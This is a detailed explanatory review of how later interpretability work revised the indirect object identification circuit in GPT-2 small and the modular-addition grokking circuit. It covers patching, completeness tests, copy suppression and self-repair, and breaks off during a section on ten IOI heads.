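# How later work revised the standard toy-task circuits, and how far they can serve as ground truth

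## What is a circuit, and why are two small tasks used as answer keys?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers automatically, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for, so researchers work backwards from the trained network to an algorithm that people can follow. They often look for circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that, its discoverers claim, carries out one particular behaviour.

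Two such accounts became standard test cases. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts which of two people in a sentence receives something. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) explained how a tiny network trained only on arithmetic adds two numbers and takes a remainder. Other researchers now use both accounts to check new tools. If a tool finds the published mechanism, they count that as evidence that the tool works.

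### Inside a transformer

Both networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; each layer reads from it and adds a result back into it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum:

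residual stream after layer *n* = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to *n* have written

Two kinds of component write to the streams, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each position, reads the streams there, and adds a weighted mixture of them to the current stream. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

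After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. If one token's logit is higher than another's by *d*, it is e^*d* times as likely to come next. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", researchers take the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" and call this the logit difference. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this type. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

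### Circuits, ablation and patching

Since every component reads from and writes to the same stream, a researcher can draw the whole network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges, together with the claim that they carry out a given behaviour. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network, so a node can be a whole MLP layer, an attention head, a head at one token position, or a single neuron. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a level of detail at which GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

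A head's attention weights may suggest what it does, but the model's output might not depend on that head. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something that carries no useful information about the prompt. The three common replacements remove different things.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggested this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes only the information that varies between those prompts. If a head's output amounts to "the name here is Mary", the average still indicates that there is a name, but not which one. Resample ablation replaces the output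 with the component's output on another prompt, such as one with different names. Conmy and colleagues preferred it, citing an argument that zeros and averages push a network too far from any state it could reach.

Resample ablation is one form of a more general technique, activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure:

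1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the names.
2. Run the network on one prompt and save its activations, the values that its components produce.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value.
4. Record how the logits change, then repeat for the next component.

Suppose the clean prompt is the one about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, so it has no right answer. Patching a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on that component, while patching a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Either way, the method detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that handles the grammar of giving would not show up here, since both sentences are about giving.

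Automated discovery methods search the graph for circuits by running many such interventions, estimating their effects from gradients, or learning which parts they can remove.

### Two paths joined by OR

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit for faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M and F(C) is that of the circuit C. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

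A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score and still be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues showed with a small example. In their example, a model has two identical, separate paths that run in parallel and are joined by an OR, so the behaviour appears if at least one path works. To use made-up numbers, say the logit difference is 3 when either path works and 0 when neither does. A researcher finds path 1 and proposes it as the whole circuit. The test ablates path 2, but path 1 still works. The score is therefore 3, the same as the full model's, even though the proposed circuit is missing half of the mechanism.

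The omission comes to light if the researcher removes the same part from both the circuit and the model:

| Part removed from both | Circuit with path 1 only | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Path 1 | 0 | 3 |

A circuit is complete if the two columns stay close whichever parts of the circuit the researcher removes. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where the backslash means "without". The one-path circuit fails because this difference reaches 3, while a circuit with both paths passes for every K.

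The same redundancy can mislead the search. If a researcher ablates path 1 alone, the output does not change, because path 2 is still there. The same is true of ablating path 2 alone, so testing one component at a time makes both paths look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching in the opposite direction works better here, because restoring either path in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needed both paths (an AND), ablation would work better. They also give the example of backup heads in real networks, which take over when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do the job.

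Researchers cannot check completeness in full in practice, because a circuit of only 20 components has over a million subsets. They test a sample instead, which may miss the subsets that reveal a problem. Partly for this reason, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, later papers often use "completeness" for a simpler test, which removes the entire circuit from the model and measures how far performance falls. In the OR example the two tests agree, because removing path 1 leaves the model's score at 3, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. With an AND they disagree, because removing path 1 alone destroys the behaviour. A circuit made only of path 1 therefore passes the simpler test, although it cannot perform the task by itself. So two papers that both report good completeness may have measured different things.

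### The two tasks

The first task is indirect object identification, or IOI. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO), the name the model has to predict, and John is the subject (S), the name that appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. They chose the task because it involves real English grammar but can be solved with a simple rule, which is to give the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Their circuit consists of attention heads that together detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name to the output.

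The second task is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Nanda and colleagues divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). Their main network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, and must output the result. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

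Its accuracy on those training questions soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low, rising to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. This late and sudden success on unseen examples is called grokking, and the paper set out to explain it. It proposed that the network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by rotation. This is a different kind of claim from the one about IOI, which picks out a few heads in a large network that does many other things. The arithmetic network does only this task, so the question is more about what algorithm it follows than where the mechanism is.

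### Why researchers calibrate on them

A tool for finding circuits always returns something, and the output alone does not show whether it is right. For an open-ended behaviour in a large model, there is usually nothing to compare the output with. The two small tasks provide a comparison, and they also have practical advantages. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 study of IOI, picked the task for its easily scored one-token answer, templates that vary along controlled dimensions, and the existing literature on its circuit. The models are also small enough that researchers can test GPT-2 small's edges one by one and run the arithmetic network on every possible question.

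An answer key is a published or built-in circuit that researchers treat as correct when they grade a tool. Papers also call it the ground truth or the reference circuit. For example, Conmy and colleagues took circuits from earlier papers, which they called canonical, and treated discovery as a yes-or-no decision about whether each edge belongs to the published circuit.

Researchers still use these tasks as answer keys in 2026. In *S^3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-2 as a "well-understood and widely used benchmark" and check whether their new method recovers circuits known from earlier work. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present *CircuitKIT*, a software library with thirteen discovery algorithms. They have tested six across several families of models and validated the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. For arithmetic, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization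 in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the known solutions to modular addition as "ground-truth baselines for interpretability research".

### A known task and a known mechanism

"Ground truth" can mean two things here. The first is the right answers to the task, which are certain. 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113 by arithmetic, and Mary gets the drink because whoever wrote the IOI templates decided so. The second is how one particular network arrives at those answers. Testing a tool that looks for circuits requires this second kind, which researchers inferred from ablations, patching experiments and an inspection of the weights.

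Different mechanisms can produce the same answers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that earlier work had found two algorithms that solve modular addition, known as Clock and Pizza. A plain table of all 12,769 answers would also produce the same outputs. The grokking network answers the training questions correctly both before and after its late improvement, but Nanda and colleagues attribute the early success to memorised examples and the later success to rotation on a circle.

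Wang and colleagues wrote down three steps that are enough to solve IOI: list the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Anyone can check that these steps give the right name, but the claim that GPT-2 small follows them needs separate evidence. The task's correct answers would be the same whether the 2022 experiments supported that claim strongly or weakly. When a new tool returns a subgraph that differs from the published circuit, either the tool or the published circuit may be wrong, and knowing that the answer is "Mary" does not help to decide which.

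## What did the indirect object identification paper claim, and what did it admit was missing?

Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for choosing "Mary" over "John". They sorted these heads into seven classes and gave each class a role in a three-step algorithm of listing names, dropping repeats and outputting what is left. They also reported tests that the circuit failed and named several parts of the mechanism that they did not understand, so the 26 heads are an incomplete ground truth.

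### The Mary and John sentence, head by head

The circuit works at a few positions in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", the model can detect that the name has appeared before. At the final "to", it produces the next word. Researchers label each head by its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

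| Class | Heads | Job, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the same repeat by another route |
| S-Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", collect that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
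| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Replace the name movers when a researcher ablates them |

It is odd that the circuit includes induction heads, because their usual prediction doesn't help with this task. An induction head normally continues a repeated sequence. If "John went" occurred earlier and "John" occurs again, the head attends to "went" and predicts that it will come next. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model instead uses these heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", which gives it a second sign that the name is repeated. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial from the widely used software library TransformerLens, partly replicates the paper.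 It suggests that the model may use induction heads here because it already had them for other purposes and they happen to respond only to repeated words.

### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads in the reverse of this order. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. Ordinary activation patching cannot do this, because changing one head also changes every later head that reads from it. They therefore developed path patching, which isolates the route from one head (the sender) to one destination (the receiver):

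1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender set to its value from the unrelated-names prompt. Hold all other heads at their original values, and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save the value that the receiver would take under these conditions.
4. Run the IOI prompt a last time, changing only the receiver to the saved value, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

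Since the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the sender can influence the receiver only directly or through MLPs. Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

When the researchers patched each head's direct path to the logits, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 cut the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. The researchers called the first three name movers, and these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers multiplied a name's vector by the head's weights, which gives the head's output if it attends only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For 10.7 and 11.10, they reversed the sign of the weights and got 98%, compared with 12% for an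 average head. These two heads also attend to names, but they lower those names' logits.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every earlier one, attends where the two match, and copies a third vector, the value, from there. The name movers' values seemed to be simple copies of the names, so Wang and colleagues patched their queries, and four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the four were labeled S-Inhibition heads, with S for the subject.

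The four S-Inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, but they help the name movers avoid the first. Some earlier head must therefore have already brought information about the first "John" to the second. Patching the S-Inhibition heads' values identified two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Patching their keys added three heads with blurrier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which the paper calls fuzzy. Finally, patching the induction heads' keys identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. The S-Inhibition heads pass on the repeated name and, more importantly, its position.

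The evidence is stronger at the end of this chain than at the beginning. Wang and colleagues tested the early heads outside IOI on a sequence of random tokens that repeats once. Most of the heads behaved as their labels predict. For example, 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest of all heads for attending to the previous token. Head 0.10 did not show up as a duplicate token head, though it did attend to repeated names in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues also say they lacked time for some checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads.

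### How the backup heads came to light

Most classes contain several heads that do much the same thing, so the researchers tested whether they had missed any by ablating all three name movers at once. They had identified these as the heads that write the answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the first round of path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had barely mattered before were now the main contributors. TransformerLens' demo shows the same effect with a single head on eight prompts. Head 9.9 contributes 2.99 of a total logit difference of 3.55, so removing it ought to leave about 0.57, but the measured value is 2.92. The drop is smaller than expected partly because the negative head 10.7 becomes less negative, which adds about 1, and partly because head 10.10 becomes more positive, which adds about 0.8.

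The eight heads that the paper calls "backup name movers" are less alike than the name suggests. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours "John", the wrong answer, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The eight have in common that they belong to no other class and that their effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, a threshold Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. They add that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

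The exact list of heads matters more to someone who grades a tool head by head, and that list did change. The abstract that Wang and colleagues presented at a 2022 workshop gives 28 heads, as does the one on the page of ICLR, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper. The full text gives 26. TransformerLens' demo notes that one revision added head 9.0 to the backup heads and removed 11.3. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of ablations, first reproduces the backup behaviour and still uses exactly the later list's three name movers, eight backup heads and two negative heads.

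The original 2022 paper already described both unusual classes of heads. The many later studies of them added new explanations. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that heads which seem to step in after an ablation were pushing against the name movers all along.

### A high score and a failed test

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, taking the averages over prompts with three unrelated names. They didn't average over IOI prompts because every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average would still indicate that some name is repeated, which is part of what the model has to work out. In an earlier version of the work, they had mistakenly averaged over IOI prompts, and ablating the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have little effect.

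The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. That is the paper's headline result: the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

To test completeness, the researchers chose sets of heads to remove in three ways. When they picked heads at random or removed a whole class at a time, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. The third method, a greedy search that built up a set one head at a time to widen the gap between the two scores, found gaps of up to 3.09.

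By coincidence, 3.09 is also 87% of 3.56, but here a higher percentage is worse. It means that after some removals the circuit and the model differ by almost the model's entire logit difference. One of the removed sets consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of these sets, so they knew that the circuit was incomplete but not what it lacked.

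Under the paper's last criterion, minimality, a head belongs in the circuit if removing it changes the score once some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 heads pass, but some only barely. Removing 9.0 or 11.9 lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the model's logit difference. Changes in either direction count. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the last name mover, 9.6, *raises* the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11.

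These figures come from an appendix that is not fully consistent with the main text. The appendix gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, but the main text's gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit implies 3.10. At 2.62, the circuit would recover 74% of the model's performance instead of 87%. The paper does not mention the discrepancy, so the appendix is more reliable for comparing removals with one another than for judging the circuit's overall score.

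### Why the simpler circuit came closer

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with 13 heads. It keeps the name movers, the S-Inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, but leaves out the backup and negative heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they published.

The paper calls the two scores comparable and does not explain why the full circuit did worse. The appendix suggests a reason, since removing both negative heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. These heads are a real part of the model but lower the score, while the backup heads contribute little as long as the name movers are working.

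This can penalise the better description. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.5 to a model's logit difference, the negative heads contribute −1.5, and many small unidentified components contribute 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with only the name movers matches that total exactly, because the two contributions it leaves out cancel. Adding the negative heads lowers the circuit's score to 2.0, although the circuit now describes more of what the model does.

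The completeness tests partly separate the two circuits. If a researcher removes the name movers from both the small circuit and the model, the model still has its backup heads, which the small circuit lacks. The full circuit holds up much better under such removals. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. A tool that returned the 13-head version would therefore beat the published circuit on faithfulness but still be penalized for every backup and negative head it missed.

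### Prompts that repeat Mary's name as well

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating the right name should cause it to make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the clause in which John gives something. As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
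|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. The baseline error rate depends slightly on the sample. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, a forum post, reports 1.348% errors over all of the roughly nine million prompts in which the subject's name comes first. With either baseline, the increase to 23.4% is large, and it is in the direction predicted from the circuit.

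The prediction was not hard to make. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, and one of the team came up with them in about an hour. More awkwardly for their account, GPT-2 small still prefers the correct name on more than three-quarters of these prompts, even though the circuit's three steps would remove both names and leave nothing to output. Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a similar prompt that the model answers correctly with about 89% confidence.

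How the extra "Mary" appears also seems to matter. Another forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, describes 128 matched pairs of prompts in which the second "Mary" is only part of a place name, as in "Mary Park". The logit difference fell by just 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate token heads responded to the repeated "Mary" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, but the S-Inhibition heads mostly still attended to the second "John". Something other than repetition determines where the S-Inhibition heads attend, and the three steps do not include it. The 2022 paper had already reported a related problem with its adversarial prompts, where the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", but left it for future work.

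### What the researchers said they did not know

The largest omission is the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left them running in all their tests of the circuit, so the 87% is the score of 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP does little, but ablating all of them except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, and the model then gives "John" the higher logit. The later MLPs together do something the task needs, but Wang and colleagues do not identify what. They also say that they do not explain the effect of layer norms, the rescaling steps between components.

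The researchers could not explain why the circuit's S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". This is a serious gap, because the choice between the names depends on that attention. They also did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to serve as a pointer.

*Interpretability in the Wild* offered guesses, labelled as such, about the two strangest classes of heads. The negative heads might let the model "hedge". Training penalises confident wrong answers very heavily, so a head that always reduces the model's confidence might help overall. The backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spares. Neither idea was tested. When the paper came out, Nanda published a list of open problems from two of its authors, Alexandre Variengien and Arthur Conmy, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability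 in the Wild*. The list included whether dropout causes the backup heads' compensation and what role the MLPs play, a question Variengien rated "quite broad and hard".

In his part of the list, Conmy asks whether the circuit is informative about other models. He noted that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does IOI by combining MLPs. In the paper's own brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, a small set of heads directly affected the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

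Looking back on the project, the team's two main lessons were that causal interventions such as patching are extremely powerful and that they are easy to get wrong, as their own early choice of averages had shown. They attributed the work's success to their choice of a crisp task with a simple rule, which they had picked because they expected to be able to explain it, and they called this "streetlight interpretability". They thought the task was probably unrepresentative of what language models do, and suspected that most behaviours come from a great many small heuristics spread across the network.

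"Interpretability in the Wild" also gives no good explanation for why the logit difference on IOI varies so much between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40%. According to the paper, GPT-2 small likely uses slightly different circuits for different sentence templates, and the published circuit is likely just the most active one across the whole set.

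## What do the negative and backup name mover heads do?

When GPT-2 small is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the negative heads lower that word's logit. In an IOI prompt, that word is "Mary", which happens to be the right answer. The backup heads attend less to names while the name movers are copying one, and more after a researcher ablates the name movers. Researchers disagree about whether the ablation switches the backup heads on or only exposes an influence they already had. Later work has replaced Wang and colleagues' guess that the negative heads "hedge", and weakened their guess that dropout produced the backup heads.

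### Lowering a word the model is about to repeat

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of IOI prompts. One of their examples is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head works in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
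3. The head lowers the logit of "love".

Suppressing "love" makes "war" more probable, although the head doesn't act on "war" directly. On IOI prompts, the name movers perform the first step by raising the logit of "Mary". Head 10.7 therefore attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit. It does this because the model is about to copy "Mary", not because the head promotes "John".

The researchers checked the second and third steps in the head's weights. For the third, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. In 84.7% of cases, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. For the second step, they gave the head a query representing a predicted token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the same token 95.7% of the time. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them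 at the output, so a head that merely matches similar vectors might do as well. When they repeated the test with input-side vectors for both the query and the keys, the match was much weaker, so the head does seem to respond to predictions.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, McDougall and colleagues stripped out everything else. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from their normal values, and compared this with the movement when they mean-ablated the head's direct effect altogether:

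share explained = 1 − (movement with the stripped-down head ÷ movement with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with only the output restricted, and 95.2% with only the attention restricted. In the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the output most, the stripped-down version preserved 88.1% of the head's effect. These figures are unusually high for a claim about everything a head does, rather than what it does on one task. However, the paper does not explain when the head suppresses strongly and when it suppresses only a little, which is an important gap.

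Copy suppression is more specific than hedging. A hedging head would lower the model's confidence in general, whereas 10.7 acts on a token only if it is already in the text and the model is predicting it. Hedging was also a guess about why training would produce such a head, and that question remains open. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head might curb overconfidence, undo crude copying by earlier layers, or cancel a side effect of using the same matrix for input and output. They found that 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than other heads do, which supports the first explanation, but they warn that this could be incidental. The third cannot be the full explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which have separate input and output matrices.

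### Two kinds of compensation

Copy suppression explains part of why ablating the name movers does so little damage. When the name movers no longer raise the logit of "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the model loses a negative contribution along with the positive one. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' contributions to the logit difference.

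Much of the rest came from the backup heads. Negative heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, while backup heads raise it. When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Both changes lower the logit of "Mary", and ablating the name movers reverses them.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues edited the queries of later heads to separate the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary" from the rest, and found that this part made little difference to most backup heads. Those heads must be responding to something else that the name movers write, which the paper does not identify. Even for the negative heads, the part that raises "Mary" explained only some of the response.

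### The Hydra effect

The same kind of compensation appears beyond GPT-2 and the task of predicting names. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time and compared two measures of its importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the answer's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation may also damage later layers that use the missing output.

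When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. They named this compensation after the mythical Hydra, which grows new heads when one is cut off. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so McGrath and colleagues' result shows that compensation can arise without it. They say this disproves the earlier guess about backup heads, but that claim is slightly too strong, because dropout might still have contributed to compensation in GPT-2 small.

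Part of the 70% came from late MLP layers rather than from attention layers taking over. These MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate this "erasure" from true self-repair. An early component outputs *x*, a later one outputs *f*, and the final result is *x* + *f*. If *x* is normally 2, the two cases look like this:

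| | Intact | *x* set to 0 | Change in *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: *f* always cancels *x* | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −2 to 0 |
| Self-repair: *f* supplies 2 only if *x* is missing | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 to 2 |

In both cases, ablating *x* leaves the result unchanged and raises *f* by 2. Someone who records only how much the later component changed cannot tell whether it stopped opposing or started helping.

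### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads rather than whole layers, and ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

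They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was partial and very noisy. When they ablated the same head on different tokens, later components might offset almost none of the drop in the correct token's logit on one token and more than all of it on the next, leaving that logit higher than before the ablation.

Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron at all. Before a model computes its logits, the final layer norm divides the residual stream by a factor *S*, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value *S′* and everything that remains counts for slightly more:

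change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The ratio also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, it exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

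The second mechanism is again erasure, this time by individual neurons. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7*x*, the net effect is 0.3*x*. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's −0.7*x*, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, and the other 0.7*x* counts as self-repair. A few neurons often accounted for most of this self-repair, but which ones varied from token to token. In one test, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

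Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism. They had initially assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model. The layer norm result made them suspect that many cases are side effects of ablation, which can put a model into a state that no input would produce.

### A straight line in place of a switch

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that there is a common rule after all and that researchers had missed it because they only compared a component's behaviour before and after an ablation. According to them, nothing switches on. A later unit, such as a neuron or a head, contributes

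own + γλ

to the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. λ is the strength of the signal from an earlier component, and γ is the unit's fixed sensitivity to that signal. "Own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is neutral.

To vary λ, the researchers use pairs of prompts that differ only in which answer is right. At λ = 1 the earlier component keeps its normal activation. At λ = −1 it gets its activation from the other prompt, so it favours the wrong answer, and at λ = 0 it gets the midpoint of the two. At each setting, they replace the later unit's activation with its value on the other prompt. The unit's contribution is the amount by which this reduces the correct answer's lead.

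Take a unit with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5:

| Signal from the earlier component | λ | Contribution of the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.2 |
| Swapped | −1 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |

An ablation typically removes the signal, which puts λ near 0. Own and γ are the same in all three rows, but a researcher would see the unit's contribution go from −0.3 to 0.2 and might conclude that the unit had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it. If own were 0.5, the contributions would be 0, 0.5 and 1, and the unit would look idle until the ablation.

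Head 10.7 behaves much like the unit in the table. Wang and colleagues reported that its contribution changed from strongly negative in the intact model to positive after they ablated all three name movers. We would expect a value closer to zero from copy suppression alone, unless the damaged model starts to predict "John". Head 10.7 would then suppress "John", which also raises the logit difference.

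Most of the evidence for the rule comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays. They fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and tested it at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the unit's range.

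Layer norm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing it does.

The rule could also explain some of the noise in earlier studies. An ablation that replaces an activation with the same fixed value on every prompt corresponds to a different λ each time, and that λ is far from zero when the two prompts in a pair have similar activations. When name mover 9.6 is mean-ablated on IOI prompts, the median λ is about zero, but 40% of prompt pairs have a λ outside the range from −1 to 1, where the relationship is often no longer linear. For name mover 9.9, only 8% of pairs fall outside that range.

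### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with 300 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names trade places. They varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, the only later layers.

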